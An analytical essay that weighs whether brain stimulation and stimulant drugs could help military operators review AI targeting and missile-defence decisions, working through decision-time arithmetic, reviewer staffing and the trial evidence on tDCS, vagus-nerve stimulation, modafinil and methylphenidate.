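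In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated a single rate for human thought and action in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. Each word has about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

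Only choices that affect the result count towards the rate at which a person processes information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key changes the text but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities. People making simple laboratory choices handle about 5 bits a second and a StarCraft champion about 10, although reading reaches 28 to 45 and recognising objects 30 to 50. The senses take in about a billion bits a second.

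Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people thinking about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Because the fingers are not the main obstacle, Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would leave the rate at about 10 bits a second.

The estimate of 10 bits a second comes from work on a puzzle about a ratio of a hundred million to one, where the difference between 5 and 50 bits a second hardly matters. A tenfold difference matters a great deal to someone with a missile approaching. The rate also doesn't directly give the length of a decision. A choice between "approve" and "reject" carries at most one bit, which would take a tenth of a second at that rate, less than it takes to react to a light. The operator spends most of the time taking in the evidence and weighing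 it.

The rate is more useful for estimating how long the evidence takes to read. If a page holds 500 words, or about 2,500 bits, a person taking in 28 to 45 bits a second needs 56 to 89 seconds to read it. Twenty pages, roughly the length of the briefing in the US Air Force's contest with AI tools, would take 19 to 30 minutes, so even a fast reader could have spent all of the planners' typical 19 minutes reading. Faster reading probably accounted for much of the software's lead.

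### How much time an engagement leaves

The cyber figures that sceptics cite measure how long defenders have to repair a newly disclosed flaw, not how long they have to react once an attack has begun. The Zero Day Clock's average had fallen to a day in 2026, and The Cipher Brief reports the tracker's projections of an hour later that year and a minute by 2028. A ten-minute human review fits easily into a day, so a faster reviewer gains little unless there are a great many repairs to review. If the average fell to a minute, a ten-minute review and a seven-minute one would both be too slow.

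In missile defence, geometry limits the time available for a decision. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea could first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile would arrive in about 90 seconds, and at 1,000 metres a second, in 28 seconds. The missile in the British and German planners' example, which covers a mile a second, would take 17 seconds.

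Drone combat can be faster still. TU Delft's racing drone reached nearly 27 metres a second. A soldier who spots an attacking drone flying at that speed 300 metres away (an assumed distance) has about eleven seconds to shoot it down or take cover. But if two drones are manoeuvring against each other, a person who needs 550 milliseconds to make even a simple choice responds after the opponent has flown another 15 metres. If that time were cut by 30 percent, the opponent would still fly about 10 metres before the person responded.

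Dynamic targeting means striking targets discovered during an operation, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. The target's movements often limit the time for a decision to minutes. In Just Security's hypothetical case, a tank formation scatters within twenty minutes. Commanders can set a much shorter limit. The Lavender user who described spending twenty seconds on each target worked in a force where, according to reporting cited by The Cipher Brief, operators faced extreme pressure to strike at a high pace. Their superiors could have allowed more time for at least some of those decisions.

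Planned strikes on bridges, depots and headquarters leave the most time for a human decision, usually hours or days, because these targets do not move. The difficulty with planned strikes is the number of targets.

### One missile, sixty miles away

If a missile flies a mile a second and the radar detects it 60 miles out, the officer on watch has 60 seconds before it arrives. If the officer needs 20 seconds to judge whether it is hostile, an augmentation that reduces this by 30 percent, to 14 seconds, saves six seconds, in which the missile flies six miles.

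Whether those seconds change the outcome depends on how long the ship's own defences need. If the interceptor takes 10 seconds to launch and reach the missile, the officer has 50 seconds for a 20-second judgement, so the ship can fire in time with or without the saving. The officer could use the extra seconds for a second look, but the ship's survival does not depend on them.

More generally, let *D* be the distance at which the radar detects the missile, *v* the missile's speed, *F* the time the interceptor needs and *J* the time the officer needs. The officer has *D*/*v* − *F* seconds. An augmentation that cuts *J* by 30 percent makes the difference between too late and in time only if

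0.7 × *J* ≤ *D*/*v* − *F* < *J*

With the figures above, augmentation makes the difference only when the officer has at least 14 seconds but less than 20 for judgement, which means the radar detects the missile between 24 and 30 miles away. An unaugmented officer is fast enough if the missile is detected further out, and even an augmented one is too slow if it is detected closer in, as in the planners' own case of detection at 20 miles.

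The case for augmentation is stronger when there are several missiles at once. If they arrive together at 60 miles and each needs a separate judgement, an unaugmented officer can deal with two in the 50 seconds available and an augmented officer with three. But two unaugmented officers could deal with four, and automatic mode would remove this limit, at the risk of a mistaken shot.

### A thousand targets in a day

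If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a proper review of each takes 10 minutes, the reviews take 10,000 minutes in total. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the force needs an average of 6.9 reviewers on duty around the clock, or seven in practice. The table compares this with other ways of doing the work. The five-minute row shows the result if software that gathers the evidence halves the review time.

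| Time for each review | Reviewers needed at a time | People needed for three eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, unaided | 7 | 21 |
| 7 minutes, 30 percent faster through augmentation | 5 | 15 |
| 5 minutes, with better software | 4 | 12 |
| 20 seconds, as the Lavender user described | 1 | 3 |

The augmentation saves two posts, or six people over the day, but the force would have to drug, stimulate or implant the other fifteen reviewers. Hiring six more reviewers would achieve the same result with no medical risk.

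The last row shows why commanders may not bother with either. One person who gives each target 20 seconds can clear the whole list in under six hours. No drug saves that much time, and only the quality of the review suffers. The Cipher Brief argues that if people cannot really verify the machine's work, a force should slow the system or narrow its task until they can, or admit that the machine is in effect deciding.

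Supporters could fairly object that trained reviewers are scarce and targets do not arrive evenly. If all 1,000 arrived and had to be reviewed in the first six hours, the force would need 28 unaided reviewers working at once, or 20 augmented ones. It might not find the extra eight reviewers in the first days of a war. Augmentation could then serve as a stopgap, but so could postponing the least urgent strikes.

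### The middle band

These examples leave a fairly narrow range of decisions in which augmenting an operator could matter. They are decisions that take seconds to minutes, and that one person has to make and cannot easily share. No plausible improvement would make a person fast enough to respond in milliseconds, and when people have hours, a force can add staff or take longer.

Several real tasks fall into this band. If a civilian walks into the target area, an operator guiding a missile may have only seconds to divert it, too few to brief a colleague. A pilot supervising armed drones from a single-seat fighter has no room for a second reviewer and may lose contact with anyone on the ground. Nadler and colleagues mention tank gunners, who often must watch their surroundings, identify targets and operate robotic controls at the same time. A tank cannot take on more crew when the work increases.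 A warship's captain can share the work of identifying an approaching aircraft but must make the final decision alone, perhaps within a few minutes.

Even in this band, redesigning the task can be an alternative to augmenting the operator. An air force could give the pilot two drones instead of five, and an army could let software watch for threats while the gunner aims. The band also shifts as technology changes. Faster missiles leave no time for decisions that used to take a minute, while longer-range sensors give operators more time. An implant that takes years to develop might be ready only after the task it was designed for has moved out of the band.

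In the blue-P experiment, Woods and colleagues found that people who responded faster also tended to make more mistakes. An operator could save six seconds by looking less carefully, but a commander could order that without any augmentation. A useful augmentation would have to shorten the judgement without making it worse.

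## Trials of brain stimulation for vigilance and multitasking

For more than a decade, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have tested whether a weak electric current through the scalp can keep people alert and help them handle several tasks at once. Their early trials found large gains, but later trials, some with many more participants, have mostly found small gains or none.

### How the current may work

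The trials mainly use transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a form of tES in which a steady current of about 1 or 2 milliamperes (mA) flows between two electrodes. The anode usually sits on the scalp above the part of the brain researchers want to influence, and the cathode sits elsewhere on the head or on the upper arm. Nadler and colleagues explain that the current slightly shifts the voltage across a brain cell's membrane, which makes the cell more likely to fire near the anode and less likely near the cathode. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire on its own.

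The usual target is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the upper forehead that is active when people sustain attention, plan, or hold information in mind while using it. In theory, if the current makes this area slightly more excitable, people should attend better and switch between tasks more easily.

Experiments have complicated that theory. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* (Santander, Leslie and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which 1 mA and 2 mA had opposite effects on the cells that control movement. In other work, the effect of 1 mA reversed after 13 minutes. The current also spreads well beyond the target. The Air Force team's own paper, *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2016), suggests that an electrode on the forehead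 may stimulate a facial nerve that connects to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem centre that regulates wakefulness, in which case the device would mainly be waking people up.

The current makes the skin tingle, so participants may try harder simply because they know they are receiving it. Researchers therefore give a control group sham stimulation, in which the current runs for about 30 seconds and then stops. In the 2016 Air Force trial, codes entered into the device determined whether each person received real or sham stimulation, and neither the participant nor the researcher knew which until the study ended.

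People also respond differently to the same current. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025), a review by Australian, British and US defence scientists, describes differences linked to the thickness of the cortex, personality and existing skill. In one experiment, tDCS made novice musicians improvise more creatively but made experts worse. The same person may also respond differently from session to session, so a successful test doesn't guarantee a benefit later.

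### Staying alert on a long watch

In 1943, the British Air Force's airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied their working conditions and recreated them in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a hand move around a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). Researchers still use versions of this clock test to measure this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

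A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at seeing them, or may only have become more reluctant to report them. Researchers separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose someone detects 80 percent of signals at the start of a watch and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the occasions when there is no signal, which gives a *d′* of 2.49. An hour later the same person detects 65 percent and raises false alarms on 2 percent, for a *d′* of 2.44. They miss many more signals but can tell a signal from the background almost as well as before. Stimulation that only made them readier to press the button would bring back both the detections and the false alarms. In air defence, a false alarm may mean mistaking an airliner for a threat.

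The early Air Force results on vigilance were impressive. In 2014 McIntire and colleagues stimulated the left prefrontal cortex of sleep-deprived people and compared the effect with caffeine's. Nelson and colleagues report that stimulation improved vigilance and then preserved it for about six hours, and that it worked twice as well as caffeine and lasted three times as long. Other trials by the laboratory found that stimulation reduced or removed the vigilance decrement, and that small changes in the position of the anode made little difference. A device that clearly beat caffeine would be worth having, even though caffeine is cheap and familiar. But this account is the laboratory's own summary of its work, which McIntire co-wrote.

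Later trials have not confirmed the earlier finding. van der Groen and colleagues reviewed eleven experiments from 2019 to 2024 that used military participants or tasks, and found that brain stimulation had no reliable effect on vigilance. An earlier review of 34 papers from 2008 to 2018 had counted 26 with some positive effect.

The contrast is less sharp than those numbers suggest. The earlier count covered memory, learning and creativity as well as attention, and a paper could be counted for one good result among several. The newer finding also rests on little evidence. Four of the eleven experiments used the clock test, but two, which scanned participants' brains, did not report how well anyone had detected the jumps. In the other two, with 29 and 40 people, stimulation did not improve clock scores, although in the second, stimulating a nerve in the neck did improve performance on a simpler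 vigilance test. A trial of twelve military aviators found better accuracy on another vigilance test, but the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high.

Two larger experiments on searching for targets are more informative. In one, 98 Australian soldiers received real or sham stimulation during a threat-detection task, and real stimulation gave no significant advantage. In the other, 72 military and civilian participants in the United States practised finding objects in radar images. They improved with practice, but electrical stimulation added no further benefit.

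One possible explanation is that stimulation helps only when people are busy. Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo tested this with 120 volunteers at the University of Granada in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024). Everyone saw the same mixture of arrows and countdowns. Half only had to notice when the central arrow was out of line, while the other half also had to stop each countdown as quickly as possible. In each half, 30 people received a 1.5 mA current for about 28 minutes and 30 received sham stimulation. The current went to the right parietal cortex, an attention area towards the back of the head, through a ring of small electrodes designed to confine it.

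The stimulation helped neither half. The researchers then added data from another 120 people in their two earlier studies of the same stimulation. These people had a third job, reporting which way the arrow pointed. Their detection of misplaced arrows declined faster than in the easier versions without real stimulation, but at about the same rate with it. The benefit came from better sensitivity, not a greater readiness to press the key.

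This result is promising but not yet firmly established. The team's preregistered prediction was that the current would help people with only one job, which it did not. The people with three jobs came from earlier studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to the harder task. Those people also initially detected 82 percent of the misplaced arrows, compared with about 95 percent in the easier versions, which left more room for improvement. If the pattern is real, it applies better to an operator with a crowded screen than to one on the long, empty watch that Mackworth studied. Hemmerich and colleagues also suspect that stimulation would do harm once the load exceeds what a person can manage, as at least one earlier experiment had found.

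### A night without sleep in Finland

Some researchers now try to activate the brain's wakefulness system by stimulating the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the heart and other organs and has a branch in the ear. The stimulation activates the locus coeruleus, which is part of this system. In *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance*, Passi, Närväinen and colleagues (2026) tested the method outside the laboratory, during the training of Finnish special border troops.

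Forty-eight conscripts, all men and mostly about 20 years old, stayed awake for a night. In the evening, each wore a clip on the left ear for four minutes. Half of the clips delivered a pulsed current throughout, while in the other half the current faded to zero within the first minute. The conscripts took a ten-minute reaction test once before wearing the clip and six times afterwards, every two hours until 7 a.m. They pressed a key whenever a signal appeared, which resembles the simplest part of radar or sentry duty.

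Everyone's reactions slowed as the night went on, but conscripts who had received a higher current slowed less at 5 and 7 a.m., though not before. Each additional milliampere was associated with about 5 milliseconds less slowing at 5 a.m. and 7 at 7 a.m. By that estimate, a conscript given 20 mA would react about 54 milliseconds faster at 7 a.m. than one given 12 mA. This is a considerable difference for four minutes of stimulation nearly twelve hours earlier, since a rested person's whole reaction takes little more than 200 milliseconds.

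This result warrants caution. In the team's first statistical model, the link between the current and the slowing was not significant (*p* = 0.076). It became significant (*p* = 0.023) only in a model that allowed for the growing spread of reaction times during the night. That correction was reasonable, but a robust effect would not have depended on it. The conscripts also set their own current, turning it up until they felt it clearly but comfortably, and those who tolerated more may also have been better at coping with lost sleep. Nobody formally checked whether the conscripts could guess which device they had.

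A second test was closer to deciding whether to shoot. Digits flashed on a screen, and the conscripts had to press a key for every digit except 3. The current made no difference to how often they mistakenly pressed the key for a 3, but these errors had not increased overnight in either group, so there was little impairment to reverse. The current did not reliably reduce sleepiness either. The conscripts also took marksmanship tests, but the paper leaves out the results.

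Timing may explain why trials of this method disagree. Passi and colleagues cite an American trial in which two minutes of stimulation on each side of the neck, before a sleepless night, supported vigilance, multitasking and mood for up to 19 hours. Zhao and colleagues stimulated the ear after a sleepless night, half an hour before testing, and found that working memory improved but vigilance did not. If stimulation needs to be given the evening before, commanders would have to know in advance which night operators will go without sleep.

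### Four tasks at once

The best-known military result on multitasking comes from the 2016 Air Force trial. Nelson and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 41 at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and randomly divided them into two groups, each with eight men and two women. All used a program developed by NASA that puts four tasks on one screen. They had to reset lights and dials that changed, tune a radio to frequencies they heard, hold a drifting cursor inside a circle with a joystick, and keep fluid in tanks at the right level by switching the flow on and off.

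On the first day, everyone practised for 36 minutes without stimulation. On the second day, they repeated the practice while one group received 2 mA over the left prefrontal cortex for 30 minutes and the other received sham stimulation. The program sped up every four minutes, raising the rate of information it presented in nine steps from 0.6 to 2.2 bits a second.

The result is throughput, the amount of information in the events that a person handled correctly each second. If the program presents 2 bits a second and the operator handles 1.3 correctly, the throughput is 1.3 bits a second, or 65 percent of the input. This measures performance on one set of tasks, not the capacity of the brain. It cannot be compared with the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human thought, because the program presented no more than 2.2 bits a second and nobody could score higher than that.

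As the load rose, throughput levelled off near 1.3 bits per second in the stimulated group and near 1.0 in the sham group. The table shows the share of information each group handled correctly under light and heavy loads.

| Task | Light load (0.6 bits a second), stimulated | Light load, sham | Heavy load (2.0 bits a second), stimulated | Heavy load, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and dials | 85% | 63% | 75% | 50% |
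| Radio | 97% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| Cursor | 94% | 88% | 50% | 47% |
| Fluid levels | 82% | 61% | 46% | 43% |
| All four | 89% | 76% | 64% | 52% |

The gain was large but uneven. Stimulated participants did better with the lights and dials at every load. They managed the fluid better only at the six lighter loads, and most of the differences on the other two tasks were too uncertain to show an effect. The program calls the cursor task "targeting", but it involves no choice of target. Stimulation most clearly helped participants notice that a light or dial had changed, a task software can do by itself.

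The trial compared the groups 45 times, on the total score and on each task at every load, without adjusting for the number of tests. If the current had no effect, chance would produce about two significant differences. The trial found 27, more than the number of tests can explain. But all 27 came from the same twenty people. If the sham group happened to include a few weak multitaskers, they would have lowered its scores in many of the comparisons.

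Some results suggest that the groups may have differed from the start. The stimulated group was already ahead in the first four minutes, at the lightest load, when the sham group got only 63 percent of the lights and dials right despite a full practice session the day before. Nelson and colleagues take this early lead as evidence that stimulation works almost at once, but a pre-existing difference between the groups would also explain it. Comparing the groups' practice scores could help settle the question, but the paper does not include that comparison. On the radio task, the sham group's scores varied far more than the stimulated group's, which suggests that some sham participants struggled badly.

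With ten people in each group, the size of any effect is also very uncertain. At 2.0 bits a second the difference in throughput was 0.25, but the plausible range, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.08 to 0.42, which spans a modest improvement and a very large one. The trial does not show that the headline gain of 30 percent would carry over to an officer judging an incoming missile, because the participants handled a stream of small, familiar events rather than a single difficult judgement.

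The same laboratory ran a second study with the same tasks and current, and also tracked eye movements. Stimulated participants again had higher throughput, and they did better on the lights, dials and tanks while looking at them less often. This agrees with the first result but adds little certainty, because the study recruited 20 people and analysed only 16, eight in each group. In a separate experiment that Nadler and colleagues describe, Rao and colleagues combined training on a version of the same program with 15 minutes of stimulation at 1 mA. Stimulation again improved performance on the lights and dials, but the other task it improved was the cursor task rather than the fluid task.

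Scheldrup and colleagues used *Warship Commander*, a game that more closely resembles a weapon operator's job, in which players monitor their surroundings and identify contacts at the same time. The team stimulated the left or right prefrontal cortex at 2 mA for 20 minutes, with either the anode or the cathode over the target. None of these arrangements helped. The anode on the left, which had worked so well in the Air Force trials, had no effect. Players who had started out weak made more errors with the cathode on either side, and still did so a day later. They also got worse with the anode on the right. Strong players did not change. Splitting the players into weak and strong made the groups small, so the harm may be as unreliable as the benefits found elsewhere, but these results do not support stimulating a ship's crew.

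Nadler and colleagues found only 35 papers on tDCS and mental multitasking, and their results conflict. Two teams applied 1.5 mA over the right parietal cortex while or before people switched between judgements about numbers. The team that stimulated during the task found that participants were faster when they returned to a judgement they had just left. The team that stimulated before the task found that participants switched more slowly. Results were more often favourable when people did two tasks at once with the anode over the left prefrontal cortex. But none of the four studies that used the ring of small electrodes, which should reach the target more precisely, found an improvement in ordinary switching or dual-tasking. This casts some doubt on the idea that the current works by exciting one targeted area, although more of it may leak across the scalp when the electrodes are close together.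 Nadler and colleagues see promise in the method but conclude that the evidence does not justify widespread use in military training or operations.

### Why the early gains may have faded

Small trials can exaggerate an effect even when everyone involved is honest. With ten people in each group, a difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) to pass the usual test of significance. If the true benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in ten, and would then overstate it at least threefold. The next trial would probably find a much smaller benefit.

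A trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. The largest of the eleven recent military trials had 98 people in three groups. Trials of this size can rule out the very large effects reported in the early work, at least for their own tasks and settings, but they could easily miss a small real effect. Van der Groen and colleagues note that the effects of tES on thinking tend to be small when researchers combine many studies.

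Measuring many outcomes makes false positives more likely. A team that runs ten independent tests of a useless treatment has a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold. For vigilance alone, a team can measure detections, false alarms, reaction times and changes in each of these over the watch, so it can easily find one that has improved and base its conclusions on it.

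Selective publication would add to the problem. If 100 teams tested a useless treatment, about five would find a significant difference, and in two or three of those it would favour the treatment. A reader who saw only the favourable results would think the treatment worked. How far this has happened with brain stimulation is uncertain, because a review of published papers cannot count the trials that were never published. Results can also go unreported in published trials, as the clock-test scores did in the two brain-scanning trials.

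The decline might also have occurred because trained personnel already perform close to their best, leaving little for the current to improve. Van der Groen and colleagues raise this possibility for the soldiers who gained nothing on search tasks. For an armed force, this would be hardly more encouraging than a false positive, since trained personnel are the people it would want to stimulate.

### Dose, timing and the individual

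Supporters argue that many of the failed trials used the wrong settings, and they can point to experiments that varied one setting at a time. Ehrhardt and colleagues gave people 0.7, 1.0 or 2.0 mA while they practised two tasks at once, and only 1.0 mA improved their performance on the two tasks together. More current is therefore not always better, and the 2 mA used in the Air Force trials may be too much for some tasks.

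The timing of stimulation may also matter. In *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave students a 20-minute task in which they watched for groups of three digits in the order odd, even, odd. One group received 2 mA for the first eight minutes. Another received it from the eighth minute to the sixteenth, starting at about the point where brain recordings from five other people had suggested that vigilance was failing. A third group received no stimulation, and the analysis covered 99 students in all. Vigilance declined less with the later start. However, the control group received no current, and knowing this may explain some of its disadvantage. The comparison between early and late stimulation is fairer because both groups felt the current.

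If settings explain the failures, they should show a pattern across many studies. Santander and colleagues looked for one in 106 published reports containing 721 effects. Fifteen of the reports, with 93 effects, concerned vigilance. The team examined ten settings, including the target, the strength, length and timing of the current, the number of sessions and whether researchers had fitted the electrodes to each person's brain. Hardly any predicted success consistently. For vigilance, only the number of electrodes was clearly linked to better results, and two studies with ten electrodes may account for that. When the team pooled all five kinds of task, the settings it could include explained about 5 percent of the variation in results.

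This weakens the reply but does not refute it. A particular combination of settings might still work, and it would be hard to find among studies that differ in so many ways. Hardly any of the studies fitted the stimulation to the individual, so the analysis could not really test that part of the reply. But supporters cannot keep explaining each failure by a setting they identify only afterwards. They would have to name the dose, timing and kind of person in advance and then find the benefit, as the Granada team attempted for task load when its prediction failed.

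Individual fitting would require an armed force to calibrate the device for each operator instead of issuing headsets with a standard setting. It might also have to recalibrate the device whenever the task changed or the operator was tired. If people respond differently from one session to the next, even careful calibration might not last until the next shift.

### Side effects and real operations

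The short-term side effects are usually mild. An early review cited by van der Groen and colleagues counted the studies that reported each side effect, not the people who had it. Itching was reported in 39 percent of studies with real stimulation and 33 percent with sham stimulation, and headaches in 15 and 16 percent. More serious problems include skin damage and, mainly in patients with depression, episodes of mania. Eight of the eleven recent military trials did not report side effects. In the other three, one participant had a skin lesion that healed within a week.

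Much less is known about repeated use. Laboratory studies of healthy people typically involve three to five sessions, whereas an operator who used a device on every shift could have more than a hundred sessions in a year. Trials with depressed patients are somewhat reassuring. In one, 21 sessions of 2 mA caused more redness and burning than sham stimulation but no difference in the overall frequency or severity of side effects. Those trials did not test for subtler harms, such as less flexible thinking alongside better monitoring. Some researchers suspect that improving one ability often impairs another, and a trial that measures only the ability being targeted will not detect this. Van der Groen and colleagues also warn that soldiers who believe the device works may take more risks.

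Moving from the laboratory to operations is harder still. Helmets with sensors that record brain activity have already had problems with comfort, practicality and signal quality, and a stimulator would have similar ones. It would also have to work on people who are hungry, frightened, dehydrated or short of sleep. The Finnish trial is valuable because it addressed at least the lack of sleep during real military training.

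Stimulation may be easier to use in training than at an operator's post. In a study that Nadler and colleagues review, Wards and colleagues combined four days of multitasking practice with stimulation at 1 mA or 2 mA. Stimulation did not improve performance on the practised task, but people who had received 1 mA were faster at an unfamiliar visual search task, and remained faster a month later. A lasting gain like this would let a force stimulate its trainees and then send them to their posts without a device. However, this is a single result, and it appeared on a second task after the first had shown no benefit.

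Participants in these experiments watched clocks, tuned radios and looked for objects in images, and the researchers knew the right answer every time. None of the experiments gave participants a machine's recommendation to check. No trial has measured whether stimulation would help an operator spot a machine's bad advice or would only speed up approvals.

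## What drugs and brain–computer interfaces add

Air forces already give stimulants to tired aircrew, so drugs have a longer operational record than brain stimulation. Stimulants keep sleepy people alert, but there is much less evidence that they help rested people judge well. Most brain–computer interfaces save little time, because the part of the operator's task they speed up is already very short.

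### Keeping a tired operator awake

Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested stimulants under conditions an operator might face on a night shift. Their 32 volunteers from the Royal Netherlands Air Force, 21 of them pilots, had typically been awake for 17 hours by midnight. On three nights, each person then took 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo, and no one present knew which. Until 8 a.m. they repeated two ten-minute tests. In one they pressed a key whenever a signal appeared, and in the other they steered a dot with a joystick while watching for a hexagon.

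Modafinil and caffeine both beat the placebo on almost every measure, although neither improved steering. By 8 a.m., people who had taken modafinil did better on the simpler reaction test and felt less sleepy than those who had taken caffeine. The drugs improved reactions on that test within two hours but took about four to help on the joystick test. A weapon operator would therefore have to take the pill hours before an attack that may be unexpected.

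In a Belgian study, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025), eleven military student pilots stayed awake for two separate nights. On one night they took 200 milligrams of modafinil in the evening and another 200 eight hours later, and on the other they took a placebo. At 4 a.m. their average reaction time was 333 milliseconds on the drug and 383 on the placebo. In a ten-minute test, they missed a signal or took more than half a second to respond about three times on modafinil and twelve times on the placebo. For someone watching a radar screen, having nine fewer of these lapses matters far more than the trivial 50-millisecond improvement in reaction time.

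Modafinil helped some students much more than others, and these differences were stable through the night and the following day. An air force could therefore test its crews in advance and give the drug only to those who respond well. It would also have to plan for sleepiness the next day, because the students felt sleepier then after modafinil than after the placebo.

Stimulants still work after far longer without sleep. In *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005), 48 young adults stayed awake for 85 hours and took one of the three drugs or a placebo after 64. All three drugs restored simple reactions about equally well for two to four hours. Caffeine and modafinil also improved performance on some harder tasks that required planning or flexible thinking, while dextroamphetamine, the form of amphetamine that doctors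 usually prescribe, seemed to worsen performance on others.

### What stimulants do for rested people

A well-rested operator has less to gain from these drugs. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine in people who were not sleep-deprived. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. In the table, a dagger marks statistically significant effects.

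| Mental function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions together | 0.12 † | 0.21 † | 0.21 |
| Recalling information | 0.09 | 0.43 † | −0.10 |
| Sustaining attention | −0.13 | 0.42 † | 1.08 |
| Holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 0.27 † | 0.21 |
| Updating what is in mind | 0.28 † | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | Only one study |

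An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.12 to about the 55th. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which combined 19 trials in rested adults, reports a similar effect for modafinil, 0.10.

Even these small gains may be overestimates. When a study tested several doses, Roberts and colleagues used the highest because it was the most likely to enhance performance. They also excluded 22 papers that lacked the necessary figures, many of which had found no effect. However, their conclusion that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement is stronger than their data support. Its overall effect was as large as methylphenidate's but much less certain, with a plausible range from slight harm to an almost moderate benefit. The large effect of 1.08 for sustained attention comes from only three studies, whose results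 varied widely.

Methylphenidate's benefits would help an operator at a console remember a briefing, keep watching and stop a finger already moving towards "approve". But these are components of thinking, and laboratory tests measure them one at a time. Deciding whether to strike means combining many pieces of evidence, some of which conflict.

### More effort, worse choices

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three drugs on a problem that people cannot solve by attention alone. Participants saw ten or twelve items, each with a weight and a value, and had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination it could carry. Taking the items with the best ratio of value to weight is a good start, but it often leaves capacity that a different combination would use better. The number of combinations grows so fast with each added item that nobody can try them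 all, so a person has to search systematically.

Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The drug doses were at the high end of the normal adult range. Neither participants nor researchers knew who had taken what. After 90 minutes, the participants attempted each of eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

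Participants tried harder on the drugs. Methylphenidate made them spend about 29 seconds longer on a problem, and dextroamphetamine about 19. On either drug, they also moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. The extra effort did not improve their results. Participants found the best combination about half the time, which the drugs did not significantly change, and the average value they packed fell slightly.

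On all three drugs, each move also added less value on average. The drop was as large as if the problem had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more randomly.

The drugs also changed who did well. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's standing on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. Chance alone would narrow the gap between good and bad performers on a second measurement, but would not normally reverse it. This fits the British and German planners' warning about giving such drugs to strong performers.

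There are reasons not to apply the result too directly. The fall in the value packed was tiny, and the reversal was in value per move, not success. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. This is hard to explain, and some of the individual pattern may be noise. Participants also hit the four-minute limit in only about 1 percent of attempts, so the experiment did not test judgment under time pressure.

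Time pressure could make the effect more harmful, however. If methylphenidate added 29 seconds to each review of a targeting proposal, a list of 1,000 proposals would take about eight more hours. An officer with 20 seconds to judge a radar contact could not spend the extra time, and might just search the evidence less methodically. Bowman and colleagues also gave their participants standard tests of reaction time, memory and planning. The drugs' effects on those tests did not predict their effects on the knapsack problems, so a force cannot assume that a drug that improves an operator's reaction time will also improve the operator's choices.

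### Risk, haste and overconfidence

A stimulant may also change how much risk people accept. Science News Explores' *Risk-taking linked to Ritalin* describes an experiment by Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn in which healthy women gambled with play money for a real prize. The game made them lose early and then offered double or nothing. Most people would give up then, but the women on Ritalin kept gambling. An operator who commits to an attack and then sees the evidence for it weaken faces a similar choice between stopping and continuing.

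Results from other gambling tests are less consistent. The review *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stimulant medications as cognitive enhancers* describes work by Agay and colleagues in which methylphenidate made no difference on the standard version of a card-gambling task but led healthy people to make more risky choices on a modified version. The drug may therefore increase risk-taking only in some situations, and nobody has shown that it does so in targeting.

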